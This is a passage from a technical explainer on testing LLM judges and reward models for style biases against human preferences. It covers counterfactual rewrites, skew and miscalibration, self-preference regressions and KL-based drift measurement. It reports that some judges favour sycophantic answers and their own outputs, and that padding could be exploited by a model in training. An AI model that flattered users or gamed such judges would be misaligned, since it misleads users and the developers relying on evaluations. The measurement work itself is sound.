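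The researchers chose to display the traits that varied most across these tasks, so chance is more likely to have exaggerated the differences. But the pattern is plausible, since people are likely to want a song to be longer than an email to a busy colleague. A reference should at least separate the tasks that a model will perform most often.

### Disagreement among annotators

People also disagree about the same task. To study this, Movva and colleagues gave each annotator in Community Alignment their own coefficient β for each feature, and assumed that these coefficients are normally distributed across annotators. The coefficient for prose instead of a list had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The average annotator therefore prefers lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. No other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22.

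The 18% comes from the fitted curve, not from a count of people, but the disagreement seems to be real. Movva and colleagues learned an annotator's personal coefficient for this one feature from up to 16 conversations. This slightly improved predictions of the annotator's choices in other conversations, by up to 1.1% in AUC, which random clicking would not do. Preferences for prose or lists also varied with age, gender and education, and preferences about sustainability varied with country and politics. Changing who labels the data could therefore change the reference even if every annotator is careful.

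An average preference hides differences between people and between prompts. Suppose that people choose the list in 65% of comparisons between a list and the same content in prose. This could mean that 65% of people prefer lists for every prompt, or that everyone prefers lists for 65% of prompts. In the first case, a model that knows nothing about its user will please the most people by always writing lists. In the second, it should write lists only for the 65% of prompts where people prefer them. A judge that chose the list at random 65% of the time would match the average in both cases without learning anything about when people want lists.

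In the first case, where 65% of people prefer the list, a judge that always sided with the majority would choose the list every time and look far more biased towards lists than people are. To interpret such a result, a researcher needs several people's labels for each pair, and should record both the majority's choice and its size.

### When the labels themselves are biased

A more basic objection to any human reference is that people's judgements are biased too, so a judge that matches them will share their mistakes. Hosking and colleagues tested this with language models from 2023. They instructed the models to answer in different styles, including a cautious one and an authoritative one, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The instructions told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves. Leaving out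 refusals, the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error were:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found fewer errors in the more assertive answers, while the researchers found more. The researchers' sample had 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers for authoritative answers is much too large to explain that way. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels weren't strictly unbiased, but crowdworkers who miss most errors in confident answers aren't a reliable reference for accuracy.

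Overall quality ratings had a related weakness. When Hosking and colleagues used the errors to predict other annotators' ratings, refusals had the largest effect and factual errors a much smaller one. Overall ratings also followed the errors more closely when people had just checked the answer for errors than when they judged only quality. Two groups with the same tastes could therefore produce different references if given different instructions.

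These models are out of date, but the weakness was in the human readers. Recent work finds other problems with human ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines whether people rate consistently. Annotators for the PRISM dataset scored responses from 0 to 100, and some scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 20% of 683 such comparisons, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two descriptions of the same way to sabotage a nuclear reactor.

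Choices between two responses are probably more consistent than these scores, because an annotator doesn't have to remember what a 60 meant last time. The paper itself accepts that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. But even random inconsistency can distort a comparison with a judge. If attentive annotators choose the list 70% of the time, but a fifth of all labels are coin flips, the measured rate will be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. A judge that matches the attentive annotators will choose the list 70% of the time and seem to overrate lists by four percentage points.

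Inconsistency can also shift the average rating in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half. The paper treats this as evidence of a systematic bias towards permissive judgements. But part of the gap may arise simply because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, dropping inconsistent annotators could remove people with moderate views as well as careless ones. Whether such filtering improves a reward model remains untested, as the paper acknowledges.

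Much preference data comes from paid crowdworkers or contractors, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that their working conditions may also distort their judgments. The paper presents this as a plausible and testable claim, not an established effect. A developer could test it by giving raters some of the same pairs early and late in a shift.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a tension between matching people's feedback and avoiding the biases in it. How serious that tension is depends on which feature of a response is being judged. If people prefer lists for recipes after reading both versions carefully, no further fact could prove them wrong. But people can be wrong about whether a medical answer is true, however many of them agree. If a judge caught the errors that crowdworkers miss in confident answers, it would look biased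 against confidence when compared with them, and adjusting it to match them would make it worse.

### Choosing a reference

The simplest measure of what people prefer is how often a feature appears in the responses they chose. Kim and colleagues use something close to this when they try to preserve the mix of features in their labelled data. The measure is suitable only if the original pairs gave people a suitable range of responses and the new model will face similar prompts. For example, if people choose a list over prose 65% of the time and responses are paired at random, lists will make up about 36% of the chosen responses when 30% of all responses are lists, and about 76% when 70% are. People's tastes are the same in both datasets, so the 40-point difference comes entirely from the models that wrote the responses.

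Estimating feature effects from the labels avoids most of this problem, because it uses only pairs in which the feature differs. The estimates depend on the assumption that the researcher has controlled for everything else that affects people's choices, and the sustainability example shows how easily that assumption fails. However, a researcher can estimate dozens of effects from existing labels, which makes this a good way to decide which features to test more closely.

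Expert judgements are most useful for questions that expertise can answer. Doctors are a better reference than crowdworkers for whether medical advice is correct, but they have no special authority over how many headings a patient should see. Experts also share some of the crowd's tastes. On the MultiPref dataset, *Feedback Forensics* found that experts and non-experts favoured the same traits, though experts favoured them somewhat less strongly.

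People's choices on counterfactual pairs give the best evidence about a single feature, provided the two versions differ in nothing else. Bharadwaj and colleagues have a language model rewrite a response to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions have the rewriting model's habits. This works better for some features than for others. To make a response vague, they prompt the model for a broad overview that touches on many aspects without much detail. To reverse this, they prompt it for more depth on the most relevant aspect, at about the same length. Someone who chooses the second version may dislike vagueness, or may prefer one point explained well to several mentioned briefly.

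Tests with counterfactual pairs also rely on people choosing as they would in ordinary use. When two answers differ only in that one has bullet points, annotators have only the bullet points to judge and may give them more weight than they would when looking for an answer.

For format and tone, counterfactual choices are still the best reference for a judge, as long as a person has checked that the rewrites changed only the intended feature. Expert checks are better for accuracy. A trained model needs a different reference, because a 65% preference rate for lists doesn't determine how often the model should use them. To set a target, a researcher can show several people both versions of the answer to each prompt and count the prompts for which most of them prefer the list. If most prefer the list for 40 of 100 representative prompts, a reasonable target is 40%.

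Establishing what people prefer is expensive. Measuring a preference rate near 65% to within five points takes about 350 independent choices for each feature and task, and more if a few annotators make most of them. Part of the budget is well spent on showing some pairs to the same person twice, in the opposite order the second time. The repeats show how much of the disagreement comes from people contradicting themselves, and how closely even a perfect judge could be expected to match the labels.

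## Testing a judge or reward model against people

A developer who has people's choices on a set of pairs can give the same pairs to a judge or reward model and compare its choices with theirs. Counterfactual pairs, in which the two responses are meant to differ in only one feature, make the clearest test. But a language model told to change one feature of a response usually changes others too, and those changes may explain the judge's choice.

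### Why counterfactual pairs need two rewrites

The simplest test of a reward model compares its average score for responses that have a feature with its average score for responses that don't. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain why this fails. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, the difference in averages combines the effect of negativity with the effect of typos. The tester wants to know how much the score changes when one response gains the feature and nothing else changes:

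effect = average of [r(response with the feature) − r(same response without it)].

A dataset contains only one version of each response, so a language model has to write the version with the feature changed. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, which corrected typos even when told to change only the feature. To see how much these corrections matter, they picked a feature that should have no effect on a reward model, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that start with one.

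One of these reviews started with a vowel, had typos in 30% of its words and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also removed the typos, and the rewrite scored −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to start with a vowel again. This second rewrite still had no typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

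The algebra is short. Suppose that the feature adds f to the score and correcting the typos adds t. If the original scores s + f, the first rewrite (no feature, no typos) scores s + t, and the second (feature restored, no typos) scores s + f + t. Then

original − first rewrite = f − t,

second rewrite − first rewrite = f.

As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, the estimates from averages and from single rewrites fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

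The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and that they change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption can easily fail. For example, a model may add two sentences when it makes a response more flattering, but delete only one when it removes the flattery. The second rewrite has also been through the model twice. Typo correction is finished after one pass, so it cancels, but a habit that gets stronger with every pass, such as a drift towards formal wording, won't cancel completely. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under these assumptions, but not that the assumptions usually hold, and they recommend reading the rewrites.

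On several leading reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that some reported length bias in reward models may come mostly from poor measurement. Nobody knows the true effects for these models, but the typo test is a good reason to trust the double-rewrite figures more.

### Skew and miscalibration

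Bharadwaj and colleagues presented a test built on this procedure at ICLR 2026. It covers length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote both versions in each pair, so a judge's bias toward a particular model's writing can't explain its choice.

The questions are matched to the feature being tested. Tests of length, structure and jargon use single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. Tests of sycophancy use questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Tests of vagueness use questions about research on language processing, where a specific answer is clearly better.

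For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and their majority vote set the label. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain labelled the pairs for four of the features. The researchers labelled the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise, so the labellers for that feature knew the study's purpose.

For pair i, let Δᵢ be the reward model's score for the version with more of the feature minus its score for the other version. Let hᵢ be 1 if most people prefer the version with more of the feature, and 0 if they don't. Writing 1(Δᵢ > 0) for a quantity that is 1 when Δᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise,

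skew = (1/N) × Σ 1(Δᵢ > 0),

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |1(Δᵢ > 0) − hᵢ|.

If a judge picks a response instead of scoring each one, its pick replaces 1(Δᵢ > 0). People also have a skew, which is the average of hᵢ. An ideal judge would have zero miscalibration.

Two skews don't determine how often a judge and people disagree. Suppose that a judge prefers the stronger version in 75 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in 50. If both prefer it in x pairs, they disagree on

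(75 − x) + (50 − x) = 125 − 2x

pairs. The overlap x can't exceed 50, and it can't be less than 25, because 75 and 50 add up to 25 more than the number of pairs. The disagreement is therefore somewhere between 25 and 75 pairs. If the judge's choices had nothing to do with people's, x would be about 37.5 and they would disagree on about 50.

The possible range of agreement can be even wider when the judge and people prefer the stronger version equally often. If each prefers it in 50 of 100 pairs, they may agree on every pair or on none.

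### What the reward models did

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On average, they contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The table shows four of the features. The fourth column, calculated from the two skews, gives the disagreement expected if the reward models' choices were unrelated to people's.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Expected if unrelated | Miscalibration |
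|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 19% | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 53% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 49% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people's | about 50% | 50% | 40.6% |

The reward models' skew for vagueness was about 61%, and their miscalibration also exceeded 50%. The length figure is an upper limit that follows from the 39.4% average and the figures for the other four features.

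The fourth column affects how the other results should be interpreted. The low miscalibration for structure (12.6%) doesn't show that reward models can tell when structure helps, because they and people both chose the structured version about nine times in ten and so would agree on most pairs even if neither could tell. For jargon, the reward models predicted people's choices no better than random choices with the same skew would. For sycophancy, reward models and people disagreed on two pairs in five despite having similar skews, so a developer who compared only the skews would miss the disagreement.

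That disagreement may not reflect errors in the reward models, because people also disagreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three people choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous a quarter of the time, for an average rate of 75%, or slightly less if some of them answered "tie". The rate for sycophancy was 74.1%. Since people's overall skew was also near 50%, their majority on a given sycophancy pair may be little more than chance, in which case no judge could predict it well.

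The agreement rate for length was only 71.9%, but people's skew of 33.7% is low enough to show a real preference for the shorter version. The vagueness labels were the most consistent, at 85.7%, so noisy labels are a less likely explanation for the reward models' preference for vague answers. However, the researchers did the labelling themselves.

### How much 100 pairs can show

Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped pairs where people tied or split three ways. This left 85 to 98 pairs per feature, so the margin of error on a skew near 50% is about ten points.

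The gap between a judge's skew and people's has its own margin. Because both rate the same pairs, it depends on how often they disagree. If the gap is d and the miscalibration is m, both written as fractions, the margin is about

1.96 × √((m − d²) / N).

In the earlier example, with a gap of 25 points and disagreement on half of 100 pairs, the margin of error is 13 points. The reward models' gaps for length and jargon, both about 26 points, are well above this margin, but a 10-point gap would fall within it. A developer would need about 600 pairs to measure a 10-point gap to within five points, given disagreement on 40% of pairs. Testing more reward models on the same 100 pairs is no substitute for adding pairs, since an unrepresentative set affects the results for every model.

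A larger sample does not fix a flawed pair. In the paper's printed example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labelled topics, while the specific one is continuous prose. A reward model biased toward structure could choose the vague answer for its format.

The appendix also repeats the instruction for removing flattery where it should give the one for weakening structure. This is probably a copying error, since people strongly preferred the structured versions, which suggests that the pairs did differ in structure. Running an extractor over the finished pairs to check every feature, not just the intended one, would catch both kinds of problem.

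### What the judges did

The three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This gap is well outside the margin of error. Inconsistent human votes don't undermine it, because if people hardly care which version they get, a judge that usually picks the sycophantic one has a preference that people lack. The flattery was also mild, since GPT-4o was instructed not to make it over the top.

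The judges were most miscalibrated on length and vagueness. The sycophancy results also show why reward models and judges need separate tests. Replacing one of these reward models with one of these judges would have introduced a bias towards flattery that the reward model didn't have.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the change in each feature with the choices on the counterfactual pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the reward model's preferences as of people's, but the difference in sign is more important, because it means that on average the reward model leaned towards these features and people leaned slightly away from them. Structure was an exception, since both the reward model and people favoured it.

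### Who labelled the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in Skywork, the dataset used to train all four. The 65.5% win rate for structured responses given earlier also comes from this dataset. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. The researchers attribute these choices to human annotators and suggest that the reward models exaggerated a slight human preference.

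Most of the choices weren't made by people, however. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, who built the collection, list the source of the labels for all 81,973 pairs:

| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |

Even the 17% figure overstates the share of pairs based on human preferences. For 6,709 of the pairs listed as human, the labels record whether a prompt is harmful and whether a response refuses it. Liu and colleagues converted these labels into preferences by favoring refusal if the prompt was harmful and compliance if it wasn't. People rated how helpful the responses were in only the remaining 7,221 pairs, or 9% of the collection. The tested reward models used version 0.2 of the collection, for which the counts may differ somewhat.

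The 65.5% for structure therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's preferences. About half of the pairs it labelled are mathematics problems, where a stepwise layout may simply accompany better solutions. The contrast with people is clearer for jargon, which the training labels slightly favoured but people shown counterfactual pairs chose only 20.9% of the time. This would fit a bias passing from one reward model to the next, with little contribution from people.

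It doesn't prove that this happened, because the training pairs and the counterfactual pairs contain different questions and responses. Calculating the win rates separately for each source of labels would be a useful first check. If responses with jargon win only in the pairs that ArmoRM labelled, telling human annotators to avoid jargon would not fix the problem.

### Testing on ordinary pairs

Counterfactual pairs isolate a feature, but in use, a judge compares responses that differ in many ways at once. MultiPref can be used to test a judge on such pairs because people and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same 10,000 conversations. *Feedback Forensics* compares their labels by strength, which combines how often a trait differs between the two responses with how well it predicts the winner. The table shows the five traits on which the labellers differed most. The ranges come from two separate sets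 of labels for each group of people.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

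GPT-4 Turbo favoured the same traits as people, usually more strongly, but the differences were small. Assuming verbosity differs in 96% of pairs, as on Chatbot Arena, the longer response won about 66% of the time with the stricter set of experts and 70% with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for verbosity was 0.01 stronger than that of non-experts, which is less than the variation between two sets of labels from the same kind of annotator.

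Some of the remaining difference may come from people making careless mistakes. If people chose at random in a tenth of pairs, a true strength of 0.38 would appear as 0.34. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 Turbo may follow simpler rules than people, and that non-experts may follow simpler rules than experts. Both explanations could be partly right. Comparing GPT-4 Turbo with the majority vote of several people on each pair would help separate the two explanations, because a majority vote removes some of the mistakes.

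People preferred longer responses in MultiPref, but in the counterfactual pairs they chose the longer version only a third of the time. Longer responses in ordinary data often contain more useful information. GPT-4o lengthened the counterfactual responses under an instruction to change nothing else, so it could add little except padding. A judge can therefore match people closely on ordinary pairs and still reward padding, and a model in training could exploit that.

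### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge may also favour responses it wrote itself. This is hard to test with counterfactual pairs, because nobody can change who wrote a response without changing the text. A judge that rates its own responses highly may be biased, or it may write well.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores to separate the two explanations. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained annotators scored each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the same nine models then scored the answers as judges. The researchers fit a regression:

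judge's score = β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if another model in its family did) + constants + error.

The constants account for a judge's general leniency and for qualities that attract higher scores, so γ is the bonus that a judge gives its own answers over equally good answers from unrelated models. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.4 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

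The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. These biases added little to the scores, but most average scores were close together, between 0.90 and 1.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were about 0.02 apart, roughly the amount the bias added, so the choice of judge could decide which ranked higher.

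The method assumes that the human scores capture quality. If GPT-4o's answers are better in a way that GPT-4o detects and annotators miss, γ will include the extra credit it gives them. This is a real concern here because the annotators' agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, replacing the human scores with scores from judges in other families. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers. Controlling for length also hardly changed the results.

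Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use a simpler measure. A judge compares its own answers with another model's, and three other language models vote on the same pairs to provide a reference:

DBG score = judge's win rate for itself − reference win rate for the judge.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for instance, preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time. The reference figure was 54.5%, so the rate above 50% doesn't show a bias toward its own answers. If anything, Qwen slightly underrated them.

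The reference has the same weakness as skew, in that similar win rates can hide disagreement on individual pairs. On 100 pairs, people and the three-model vote gave one model win rates of 63% and 66%, but they agreed on only 74 of the pairs.

A judge can also get a high DBG score through poor judgement rather than favouritism. If a weak model deserves to win 10% of its comparisons but can't tell good answers from bad and picks at random, it will give itself 50%, for a DBG score of 40 points. Chen and colleagues found a score of 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. They conclude that larger models have less self-preference and suggest that better judgement may be the reason. But much of the small model's score could come from guessing. Having it compare two other models of similarly unequal quality would show how much.

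The regression in *Play Favorites* handles this problem better, because a judge that guesses gets a β near zero rather than a large γ. The DBG score is cheaper, since it needs no human scores. It is most informative when the two models are about equally good, because a judge that guesses then scores close to zero.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

All these tests begin with a feature that someone suspected. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, describe an automatic search for others. It starts from seven known biases and a set of pairs in which one response is known to be worse:

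1. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse response to play to one of the known biases.
2. The judge under test compares the two responses and explains its choice.
3. When it picks the worse response, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more mistakes.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the bias behind each one and merges duplicates.
5. The teacher applies each new bias to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list for the next round.

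The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models over at most four rounds. These included a preference for new or unusual information and a preference for answers that repeat the source text exactly. Among three Qwen2.5 models, the count fell from 48 to 27 to 19 as model size increased. The biases raised the error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 points on average.

The search accepts a bias if it increases errors at all, without testing whether the increase could be due to chance. It also compares an original response with a single rewrite, the same design that produced misleading results in Reber and colleagues' typo test. A capable teacher may make a wrong answer more convincing just by rewriting it, whichever bias it was told to use. Rewriting the wrong answer once without naming a bias would provide a fair comparison.

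Lai and colleagues checked whether longer responses explained the errors. On another benchmark, the rewrites raised one Llama model's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewrites to about the length of the original responses, the error rate was 27.9%. A Mistral model showed a similar pattern. Length could therefore account for much of the effect, although cutting off the end of a response may also remove persuasive content.

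The search is therefore best used to suggest features to test. It also measures errors against correct answers rather than people's choices, so it can't show whether the same features would mislead people. A developer could take the biases that raise errors most, use two rewrites to make counterfactual pairs for each, and collect human labels on the pairs.

### Testing newer judges

GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released newer models. The figures above are evidence that capable judges can have these biases, but they aren't estimates of how biased current models are.

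Lai and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, from 1,178 pairs with biased rewrites. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them, while a somewhat newer judge, a June 2025 version of Doubao-Seed-1.6, did so in 20.4%. The researchers kept only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, had misjudged in both orders, so these rates don't indicate much about how often the judges err in ordinary use. The gap between the two judges does show how poorly one judge's result predicts another's.

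A more capable judge is not necessarily less biased, so each new judge needs its own test. The search found fewer biases in larger Qwen models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers more than the weaker Claude models did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 300 judgements per feature from crowdworkers, whom they paid a dollar per submission. Human labels like these can be reused when a new model comes out, so a developer can test every new judge on the same pairs and pay only for the model calls. Keeping some of the pairs private reduces the risk that a later judge was trained on them.

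## Measuring how a model's outputs drift

A biased judge does not always produce a biased model. Training may be too light to change the model's behavior, or the starting model may rarely show the feature that the judge overrates. To check whether the bias has carried over, a developer has to count how often that feature appears in the model's responses at several points in training.

### The procedure

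The measurement takes seven steps:

1. Fix a set of prompts that resembles what users ask, and keep it out of the training data.
2. Save a copy of the model, known as a checkpoint, before preference training and after each round. Sample responses from every checkpoint with the same settings.
3. Label the features of all the responses with one unchanged extractor.
4. Compute each feature's share, overall and for each kind of task.
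5. Compare the shares with a reference chosen beforehand.
6. Estimate how much the shares would differ by chance.
7. Find out which features moved, and read some of the responses behind the change.

The prompts have to stay fixed because a model's habits depend on what people ask it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in ChatGPT's live traffic, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in responses after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more often. With GPT-5.4, the company traced most mentions of "goblin" to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which adds a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) asking for playful language. These responses were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. When OpenAI retired the personality in March, the count for GPT-5.4 Thinking fell,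 although the model itself need not have changed. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

Live traffic mixes changes in the model with changes in what users ask for. OpenAI separated the two by tracking how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so the habit was not confined to the personality where it began. A prompt set should therefore include any system prompt that many users will have, and the developer should compute shares separately for each.

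Live traffic is still useful for measuring rare features. If a word's frequency rises by 175%, from 1 to 2.75 in every 10,000 responses, a fixed set of 1,000 prompts would most likely produce no examples of it before or after the increase.

The extractor has to stay fixed too, but companies sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name. It's safest to save every response and label the responses from all checkpoints in one batch, in shuffled order, without showing the extractor which checkpoint produced each one. Saving the responses also lets the developer relabel them all with a new extractor if a company withdraws the old one.

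Comparing a trained model's outputs with the initial model's shows how far training has moved them, but judging whether the move was an improvement requires a target based on people's choices. Suppose the initial model uses lists in 55% of its responses, the trained model uses them in 45%, and people want them in 40%. The model has drifted ten points and is now closer to what people want.

### Reducing the shares to one number

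With five features and several checkpoints, a single measure of distance is convenient. KL divergence, which earlier served as the penalty for leaving the starting model, can also compare two sets of feature shares. If pᵢ is the share of feature i in the reference and qᵢ is its share in the trained model,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The unit is the nat when the formula uses natural logarithms. The formula requires shares that add up to one, so it suits an extractor that picks one dominant feature per response. If the extractor instead marks each feature as present or absent, each feature needs its own calculation, using the shares of responses with and without it.

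The table works through an invented example with the five style features from Kim and colleagues' list.

| Feature | Initial share | Later share | Change in points | p ln(p/q) | p ln(p/q) + q − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 30% | 25% | −5 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Conciseness | 20% | 8% | −12 | 0.183 | 0.063 |
| Format | 30% | 50% | +20 | −0.153 | 0.047 |
| Vividness | 10% | 12% | +2 | −0.018 | 0.002 |
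| Consistency | 10% | 5% | −5 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The divergence is 0.136 nats. Someone who saw only the labels could use them to guess which checkpoint they came from. Each label from the initial model would multiply the odds on the right answer by e^0.136, or about 1.15, on average. After 20 labels, the odds would typically be about 15 to 1.

The individual terms in the fifth column do not reliably show what changed. Format rose by 20 points, the largest change of any feature, but its term is negative because any feature that gains share has a negative term. Adding q − p to each term keeps every term at or above zero. The total stays at 0.136 because the additions sum to zero across the features. The last column shows that conciseness and format account for most of the divergence.

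KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. The reverse, KL(Q‖P), is 0.124 here, so the order hardly matters in this example. It matters much more for a feature that was rare before training. Suppose the share of responses in which emojis are the dominant feature rises from 0.1% to 10%, while another feature's share falls from 50% to 40.1% and the rest stay the same. The divergence is 0.106 with the reference first and 0.372 with the trained model first. The measure is sensitive to features the model has abandoned when the reference comes first, and to habits it has picked up when the trained model does. A developer worried about new habits might prefer to put the trained model first, but should choose the order before seeing the results.

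Empty categories cause problems in either direction of the KL divergence. If a tenth of the initial model's responses are vivid and none of the trained model's are, KL(P‖Q) is infinite. Developers usually fix this by adding a small number to every count, but the result then depends on the number added. With 805 responses from each model, vividness contributes about 0.51 to the divergence if 0.5 is added to each count, and about 0.90 if 0.01 is added. Developers should report the number they add, or merge the rare categories before making any comparison.

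Total variation avoids the problem. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in share. For the table, that is (5 + 12 + 20 + 2 + 5) / 2 = 22 points, or 0.22, which means at least 22% of the labels would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. This is easier to explain than 0.136 nats, but total variation gives a fall from 50% to 45% the same weight as a fall from 5% to zero.

Neither total shows which features moved. Clarity and format both start at 30% in the table, and vividness and consistency both start at 10%. If clarity had risen to 50% and format had fallen to 25%, with vividness at 5% and consistency at 12%, the KL divergence would still be 0.136 and the total variation would still be 0.22. A developer would want to correct a model that had begun to overemphasize formatting, but might be pleased with one that had become clearer. Developers therefore need to see the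 change in each feature's share alongside any total.

### Separating drift from noise

Two samples from the same model will never have exactly the same shares, and KL divergence can't be negative, so chance alone always pushes it above zero. For small differences, the divergence between two sets of observed shares is roughly

½ × Σ (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² / pᵢ,

where the hats mark observed shares. If both samples contain n independent responses from the same distribution, the average of (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n. With k categories, the average divergence is then

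(k − 1) / n.

AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, has 805 prompts. With five categories and 805 responses in each sample, chance alone would produce an average of 4 / 805, or about 0.005 nats, and about one comparison in twenty would exceed 0.012. The example's 0.136 is far above this. With only 100 responses in each sample, the average from chance would be 0.04, which someone could easily mistake for a small drift.

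The formula assumes that the samples are independent. But both checkpoints answer the same prompts, and a request for a recipe, for example, tends to get a list from both, so the true noise floor is usually lower than the formula gives. A developer can measure it directly by having the initial model answer every prompt twice and computing the divergence between the two sets of answers.

A bootstrap gives a margin of error for the change in each feature's share. The developer draws 805 prompts at random, with replacement, from the original 805, keeps both checkpoints' labels for each prompt drawn, and recomputes the changes in share. After repeating this a few thousand times, the developer takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results for each feature.

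Comparing the two labels prompt by prompt usually makes the estimate more precise. If 25% of the prompts switch to "format" and 5% switch away from it, the 20-point rise has a margin of 3.5 points, compared with 4.7 if the two sets of responses are treated as unrelated. Treating them as unrelated gives the two-point rise in vividness a margin of about three points, so it may not be a real change. With 25 features and four rounds, about five of the 100 measured changes would fall outside their 95% margins even if nothing had changed.

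The bootstrap works less well for the KL total, because resampling adds noise and the resulting range will lie above zero even for two identical models. A better test is to swap the two checkpoints' labels at random, with a 50% chance for each prompt. If nothing has changed, swapping makes no difference on average. The developer repeats this many times, recomputing the divergence each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the one measured with the true labels.

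Neither method accounts for random variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds can produce models with different habits, and testing on more prompts will not reveal this. Showing that one training method causes less drift than another requires several runs of each.

When model text is compared with human writing, the variation within human writing provides another baseline for judging drift. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the average stylistic difference between model text and human text by the standard error of the difference between two consecutive chunks of human text. This also addresses a loss of variety, which average shares can miss. For example, a model whose responses are all about 200 words long can have the same average length as people who write anywhere from 50 to 500 words.

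### Drift over four rounds of training

Kim and colleagues measured drift when they compared Preference Feature Preservation (PFP) with Iterative DPO and SPA. Iterative DPO labels pairs with an external reward model, while SPA labels them with the trained model's own probabilities. PFP builds on SPA and adds steps meant to keep the mix of features steady.

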